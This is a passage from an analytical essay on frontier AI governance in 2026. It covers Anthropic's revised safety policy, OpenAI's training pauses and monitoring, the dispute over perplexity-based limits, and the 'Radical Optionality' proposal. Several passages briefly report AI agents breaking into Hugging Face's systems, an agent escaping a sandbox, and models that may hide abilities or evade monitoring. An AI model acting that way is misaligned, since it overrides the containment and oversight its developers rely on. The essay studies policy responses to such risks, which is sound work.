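The policy does not list the situation in the last row separately, but it follows from the other two. Anthropic expects this situation and rewrote the policy because of it. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

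Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company far ahead could easily wait without one. Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. Semafor contrasts the old "binary trigger" with a more flexible system that, in the words of one board member, avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, so critics might accept the comparison and say the company has lost a safeguard against changing its own mind.

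In Anthropic's favour, it could have taken the easier and less honest option of keeping its promise to pause but defining the higher safety levels, which were still mostly undefined, so weakly that it would never have to. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. It has also met at least one of the public goals that now accompany the policy. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic sets these goals, can change them and grades its own progress.

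### A threshold met by a forecast

The fourth threshold was the first serious test of the new policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold itself. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress.

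Acting on a forecast leaves more time to respond. But the rule on outside review applies to models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic may not think any of its models have crossed it yet.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps to slow the company down. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. These may be the company's most costly measures, but the July policy does not list any of them among its safeguards for the fourth threshold.

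Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need six more generations to reach dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of the proposed legal length would total 360 to 540. Even these totals overstate the delay, because older models could continue the research during each wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

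### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI, which had usually seemed the less cautious of the two companies, was the first to pause some of its work. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also judged an unreleased model, Astra, to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development. SmarterX describes the evidence about Astra as preliminary.

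A trigger set in advance therefore helped cause the August pause, but OpenAI used its own judgement about what to pause and for how long. It stopped one stage of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being watched. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical.

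Anthropic did not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to its 186-page Risk Report and argued that it did not need to pause while its safeguards held.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. This looks like a judgement made at the time, since an incident prompted it rather than a capability score. Capability thresholds would not necessarily have caught a containment failure, so a plan also needs triggers for incidents.

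In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and that its strongest models keep testing the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must complete a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's goal for alerts is 30 minutes, so even if it meets that goal, noticing a problem could take about 50 times as long as stopping the job.

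These pauses weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. OpenAI paused twice in two months, and says the second pause came "at a real competitive cost". But both pauses were short, so they provide little evidence of what OpenAI would do if it needed to stop for six months.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late November OpenAI proposed that companies share their limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces

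loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands.

Under one proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and no company would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

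Perplexity has advantages as a signpost. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training, so a company could know in advance whether a training run was likely to cross a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power, the measure in SB 53, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

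Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, not what models learn through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, reports his comparison of OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss after initial training | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
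| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's published figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity trigger would not have fired during most of that progress.

Kaplan also warns that a company could shift its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. If a limit held back initial training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He suggests combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination would be harder to game, but two of the three are much harder to measure, and Anthropic has already had to revise its definition of the third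 several times.

Even with a perfect measure, companies would not know where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Without such predictions, companies cannot identify a dangerous level and set a trigger based on it. Pachocki's proposal partly avoids this problem by tying each limit to how well people can monitor the models, which they can test at the time.

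### Whether a company can bind itself

All these plans have two weaknesses. A company can rewrite its own triggers, and its rivals may not share them. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of value for each week it pauses while its rivals carry on, and would lose 5 units through lost trust if it openly broke a promise to pause. It would keep its promise if the pause lasted two weeks, a loss of 2, but not if it lasted six months, a loss of 26. If all its rivals paused too, it might lose only 0.1 a week, and it would accept a six-month pause for a loss of 2.6. But if it would lose only 1 by rewriting the promise beforehand, it would do that in all three cases. An agreement among companies therefore helps only if they would also lose a lot by rewriting it.

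Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left room to change their safeguards in 2025. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind wrote that its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

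The companies can reply that a plan cannot be adaptive if nobody can revise it. If Anthropic could not have changed its 2023 policy, it would still have to apply strict safeguards at a level of self-copying that it no longer considers dangerous, and it might have no threshold for automated AI research, which is now its greatest worry. Revisions have not always worked in the company's favour, either. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the research threshold by clarifying that steady overall progress would not count, however much AI contributed to it, but it still declared the threshold met four months later.

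This is a good argument for allowing revisions, but not for letting a company make them immediately and without outside approval. A plan could let a company tighten a threshold immediately but require 90 days' public notice and an outside body's consent to loosen one. It could also forbid any loosening while the company is training or testing a model that might cross the threshold. These rules would delay the correction of a real mistake by three months, but a company that wanted to avoid a pause would have to pause before it could loosen the threshold.

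Someone other than the company would have to enforce such a rule. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case, and OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capabilities. Both companies now meet their duties under SB 53 and the EU's rules through separate documents. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this, but says its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Some of the strictest promises are therefore in the documents the companies are freest to change.

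## Building capacity before choosing rules: the "radical optionality" proposal

Enforcing the companies' safety promises from outside would require staff who can test frontier models and a legal right to examine those models. The American and European governments have struggled to hire such staff. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that democracies should build this capacity first and settle most of the rules later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that Winter directs.

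The proposal rests on four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will begin to change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Third, governments will oversee the technology to some degree because it will have major military uses. Fourth, the institutions needed to oversee it well take years to build.

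If all four are true, a government that waits for proof of danger will start building its capacity to regulate too late, and one that writes detailed rules now will be guessing. Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and devote an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital to building that capacity, a scale of spending that makes the proposal radical.

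### Why law falls behind

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, give the EU's AI Act as an example. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses. General-purpose models came into wide use during the negotiations. They did not fit the scheme because a single model has many uses, so lawmakers added provisions for them. If these models had come into wide use after the Act passed, it might have been largely ineffective against their risks.

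People are also slow to believe in exponential growth. Winter and Bullock write that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. At that rate an industry doubles roughly every three years, whereas the task lengths that METR measures have been doubling in under four months.

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties supports the assumption about institutions, since several member states had been slow to set up supervisors. In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), Winter and Bullock, who wrote the essay, similarly complain that European precaution risks producing rules that nobody has the expertise to enforce.

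### What governments would build

The proposal puts information first. Developers would publish what they can without harming their business and report more sensitive material, such as test results, to a national agency. Employees could warn a designated office about a serious danger even if their company had broken no law. Agencies and allied governments would build secure channels for sharing what they learn, since they could not build them at short notice in an emergency.

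Winter and Bullock also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions. SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but correcting the bill's threshold would still have required a new law. California's lawmakers have since kept the final decision on SB 53's definitions for themselves.

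The remaining proposals are for government testing of models, better protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and hiring. The United States would write voluntary security standards and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. It could also keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts to call on in a crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the British budget is far too small.

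They do not match these measures to particular futures, but the British government's 2026 scenarios give a rough idea of where each would help.

| Measure | Most useful in | Least useful in |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Transformation Economy, with two main developers to watch | Open Frontier, where anyone can alter a model after its release |
| Whistleblower protection | Take-Off, if staff notice what official reports miss | Open Frontier, where many people misusing models work for no developer |
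| Information sharing | Take-Off, where Britain gets the newest systems months late | Slow Burn, which leaves time to set up channels |
| Updatable definitions | Open Frontier, as cheaper models become dangerous | Transformation Economy, where everyone knows which companies matter |
| Testing capacity | Open Frontier, where testers can download leading models | Take-Off, if the system hides its abilities |
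| Security of model weights | Take-Off, where a thief could copy a dangerous system | Open Frontier, where developers give the weights away |
| Hiring | All of them | Slow Burn needs it least |

The list would help a government identify dangerous models that anyone can download, but it offers little control over them and nothing for people who lose their jobs in Transformation Economy. A government worried about unemployment would have to prepare separately, for example by ensuring its benefits system could handle a sudden rise in claims.

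Winter and Bullock want to keep existing policy options open, including state regulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock object that the ban would have blocked state regulation without putting any federal rules in its place, and that Congress passes so few laws that the ban would probably have lasted.

### What waiting is worth

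In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the benefit of putting off an irreversible decision until more is known, which they called quasi-option value. They were writing about the natural environment, but *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that they accepted the idea could apply to any choice affected by uncertainty, new information and irreversibility.

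Suppose there is a 40% chance that frontier AI is dangerous. If so, it does 30 units of damage in each of two periods unless the government licenses it. Licensing costs 10 units per period and prevents all the damage. After the first period, everyone learns whether AI is dangerous.

| Policy | Cost if AI is safe | Cost if AI is dangerous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never license | 0 | 60 | 24 |
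| License now, with no way to repeal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then license only if AI is dangerous | 0 | 40 | 16 |
| License now, repeal if AI is safe | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Wait, when first-period damage recurs in the second | 0 | 70 | 28 |

A government that had to make a permanent choice would license now, at a cost of 20. If it can wait and learn, the expected cost falls to 16, so the option to wait is worth 4.

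That result depends on the licensing law being impossible to repeal. Winter and Bullock think regulation is hard to undo, which is one of their main reasons for waiting. But if lawmakers could easily repeal the law, licensing first and relaxing later would cost only 14. A sunset clause would therefore weaken the case for delay.

Damage can be irreversible too. If the harm done in the first period continues into the second regardless of what the government does by then, the loss from waiting is 28, and even a permanent licensing law is better. Waiting and the permanent law are equally good when a third of the damage persists. The theft of model weights, for example, does lasting damage because nobody can take them back.

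Preparation matters in this example as well. If the government learns that AI is dangerous but then needs the whole second period to hire inspectors and draft rules, it suffers damage in both periods, and waiting costs 24, the same as never licensing. Getting ready during the first period is therefore worth up to 8 to a government that has decided to wait. I find it hard to see how anyone who favours waiting could reject this part of the argument.

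Climate economists face the same choice. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting emissions now with waiting for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and nearby tipping points favour early action. AI looks closer to the case for early action, because its capabilities can double before a long study of its risks is finished.

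### Leaving AI to the market

Writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and otherwise leave developers alone. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this, because they think heavy regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by leading countries to burn dirtier fuels instead. But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect transformative AI to have military uses that could be as important. An unprepared government might then panic and regulate badly.

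Another argument for restraint is that AI's benefits are concrete while its worst dangers are speculative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which makes a legal case for regulation, attributes this view to the law professor John McGinnis, who fears that regulating AI to address existential risk would hold back extraordinary benefits.

The market's defenders have a better answer in liability law. Courts judge harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict what AI will do, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Liability therefore suits deep uncertainty well, but it fails when the damage is larger than the company could pay or when nobody is left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance and punitive damages to strengthen the incentive. Bullock (2026) regards liability as compatible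 with radical optionality, along with schemes in which private regulators compete for business under government licence. Those schemes still need a competent public office to choose the regulators.

### Precaution

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids a technology until its makers prove it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this because it ignores the harm that a ban can do. They also answer a narrower version, which holds that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They write that research would continue in authoritarian states despite a ban, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Since nobody can calculate how these risks balance, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

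Defenders of precaution can reply that option value favours restraint, because extinction is permanent while a delayed benefit usually still arrives. The historical record is also weak evidence about extinction, since no one would have survived to record a technology that killed everyone. This reply does not settle how long to wait, because people whom AI-designed medicines would have cured may die in the meantime.

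Precaution can also be milder than a ban. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Most of the measures in *Radical Optionality* would meet that standard. Winter and Bullock accept that precaution may be consistent with their approach if it includes a proper cost-benefit test.

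### Acting early on a forecast

The AI Futures Project would go much further. In *Plan A*, the scenario it recommends in AI 2040, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Winter and Bullock object to early action of this kind because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete.

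Policymakers can act early without a detailed forecast. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can scale up a technology but cannot scale it back down. People learn about the dangers partly by using the technology more and partly by letting time pass. The regulator limits the company to the scale the regulator would choose itself, given what it knows so far, and updates that limit as evidence arrives.

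Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model guarantees society a better result, whatever the company privately knows and however little it cares about public harm. A company with private bad news may choose to go slower than the limit, and society gains from its caution. A company with private good news cannot exceed the limit, so society loses some benefits but does no worse than if the regulator had steered the technology itself. If the number of technology levels is finite, this is also the only policy that offers the guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

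The theorem assumes that the company and the regulator agree on the probability of danger, whereas Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about it. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, which would require the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build. Still, it shows that a government can restrain a technology from the first day without fixing the rules permanently. The legally required wait that Amodei wants between models would be a crude speed limit.

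*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that when society can learn about the risks over time, the best path of adoption is gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. The case for slow adoption would be weaker if people learned about harms mainly from AI in use, because it would then slow learning too.

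*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to schedule an extra period of safety research. In its model, delaying the research is worthwhile only if stronger AI systems make it more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the systems built in the meantime have less protection.

Winter and Bullock also argue that their measures, unlike stricter ones, can pass. This argument was more convincing in April 2026 than it is now. California's proposed shutdown powers and the three proposals in Congress are not law, but they have brought stricter measures into ordinary politics.

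### RAND's Rideout strategy

A week after the essay appeared, RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which also aims to keep later options open. Frelinger and Mueller worry that the United States will race towards AGI because it expects the first country there to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, they propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race.

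To protect a government's choices, Winter and Bullock want it to know more about its own developers and be able to restrain them, whereas Rideout wants to prepare it to withstand what other countries do with AI. Resilience would help in Open Frontier, where reporting duties and securing model weights achieve little, and it doesn't require agreement about when to regulate. But it gives the government no way to stop an American company from building something dangerous, and rivals might mistake some of the military preparations for plans to attack.

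*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, makes an economic case for resilience. It treats AI accidents as normal and finds that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive lead.

In September RAND followed with a broader "Freedom of Action" strategy. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. The strategy covers seven possible approaches, from American dominance to a verified worldwide halt, and five uncertainties that should determine the choice between them. These include how close the danger is and whether countries can cooperate on restraint. RAND proposes spending money now on things several approaches need, such as technology for verifying agreements.

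Spending can also close off options. A country that builds up its AI to gain dominance will find it harder to persuade China to develop superintelligence jointly, another of the seven approaches. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has to decide which ones to keep, and that requires some view of which futures are likely.

### Are the measures nearly free?

Winter and Bullock say their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. That seems about right for reporting requirements. They estimate that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required roughly five companies to each email the government every few months. Such an email takes little work only if the company has already run the tests it describes, but the leading developers mostly do run them.

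The proposal acknowledges some other drawbacks. Publishing too much can give away trade secrets, and an overly broad whistleblower law might help an employee leave with them. A dismissed employee might also bring a frivolous lawsuit. Audits are a heavier burden than reports.

Security is the hardest of the essay's measures to describe as cheap. Voluntary standards cost a company little if it ignores them, but then they provide little protection. Keeping out a determined foreign government would be very expensive and may not yet be possible. The essay's security measures are therefore cheap partly because they fall well short of the protection it says is needed.

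The discussion above covers only the cost to companies. If AI causes serious harm while the government is still preparing, the people harmed bear the consequences of the delay.

### The 5% argument

Winter and Bullock defend almost unlimited spending by arguing that a measure is worth buying if it has a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history. They say the cost would be justified a thousand times over. At a 5% chance, that requires a benefit 20,000 times the cost, so a $100 million testing programme would have to produce $2 trillion in benefits if it succeeded. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but many positive impacts would be worth much less.

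The argument also assumes that the programme does no harm in the other 95% of cases. If the programme has a 6% chance of causing a $2 trillion loss, perhaps because a rival steals the secrets the government has collected, the expected net loss is about $20 billion, and it grows with the stakes. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, but applying that exception requires someone to estimate the chance of harm before spending the money.

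The radical optionality proposal makes a similar argument against precaution, that AI's potential benefits may be as large as its risks. If enormous stakes alone cannot justify a ban, they cannot justify unlimited spending either. Political capital is also limited, and a minister who uses it all on hiring reform has none left for whistleblower protection.

### Who decides that the time has come

Governments are supposed to regulate once the need becomes clear, but Bullock admits that people may disagree about when that has happened. After the break-ins by AI agents and OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, someone who wants strict rules could say that the time had plainly come, while someone in McGinnis's position could say that the companies had dealt with the problem themselves. The essay recommends if-then rules as one way to make regulation flexible, but it does not propose a trigger for its own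 strategy. A legislature could add one, for instance by committing to vote whenever government testers confirm that an AI system has a specified ability.

The opposite worry is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to prevent this, although the politicians may be the problem. They describe how the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Partly for this reason, they left wider emergency powers off their list. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

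One reader of Bullock's article doubted that an agency without political independence could build an expert staff. A week earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

### Whether capacity lasts and gets used

Building capacity preserves options only if the capacity lasts until policymakers need it. The Biden-era reporting rule was the kind of capacity measure Winter and Bullock recommend, and the companies had not objected to the basic idea. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Capacity set up by law, with several years of funding, would be harder to remove, but it would need votes in Congress that have been difficult to find.

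A minister under pressure to regulate can also use capacity as an excuse for delay, by pointing to a well-funded institute and saying that it is studying the matter. More encouragingly, the quick review that Newsom ordered in California suggests that a government with a few outside experts can write proposals without a large permanent staff, though it doesn't show that the government could enforce them without one.

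### Risks that supporters of adaptive governance admit

Reuel and Undheim want AI rules to change as the technology does, but they list four dangers of frequent revision, including that it can leave gaps in oversight and be too hasty for careful analysis. To allow time for that analysis, they would reserve fixed periods for study and public consultation. Winter and Bullock likewise acknowledge that an agency that skips consultation can act faster but hears less from the public.

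A third danger is regulatory uncertainty. A company that expects rules someday, but doesn't know which or when, may put off an investment or rush a product out before the rules arrive. Reuel and Undheim suggest published timetables, small trials and transition periods in which both the old and the new rules are valid. Committing to a timetable means giving up some of the flexibility that justified waiting, as the EU did when it chose fixed dates for its high-risk duties.

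The fourth is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. The danger is unusually large in AI because the companies have most of the expertise and computing power. Reuel and Undheim propose funding independent experts and suggest setting aside about 3% of AI investment for governance and safety. They also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that AI systems might themselves influence the rules one day. The reserve corps is a more immediate concern because its members would advise the government on rules for companies where many of them still worked or owned shares. They would have to declare those interests and stay out of decisions about their own employers.
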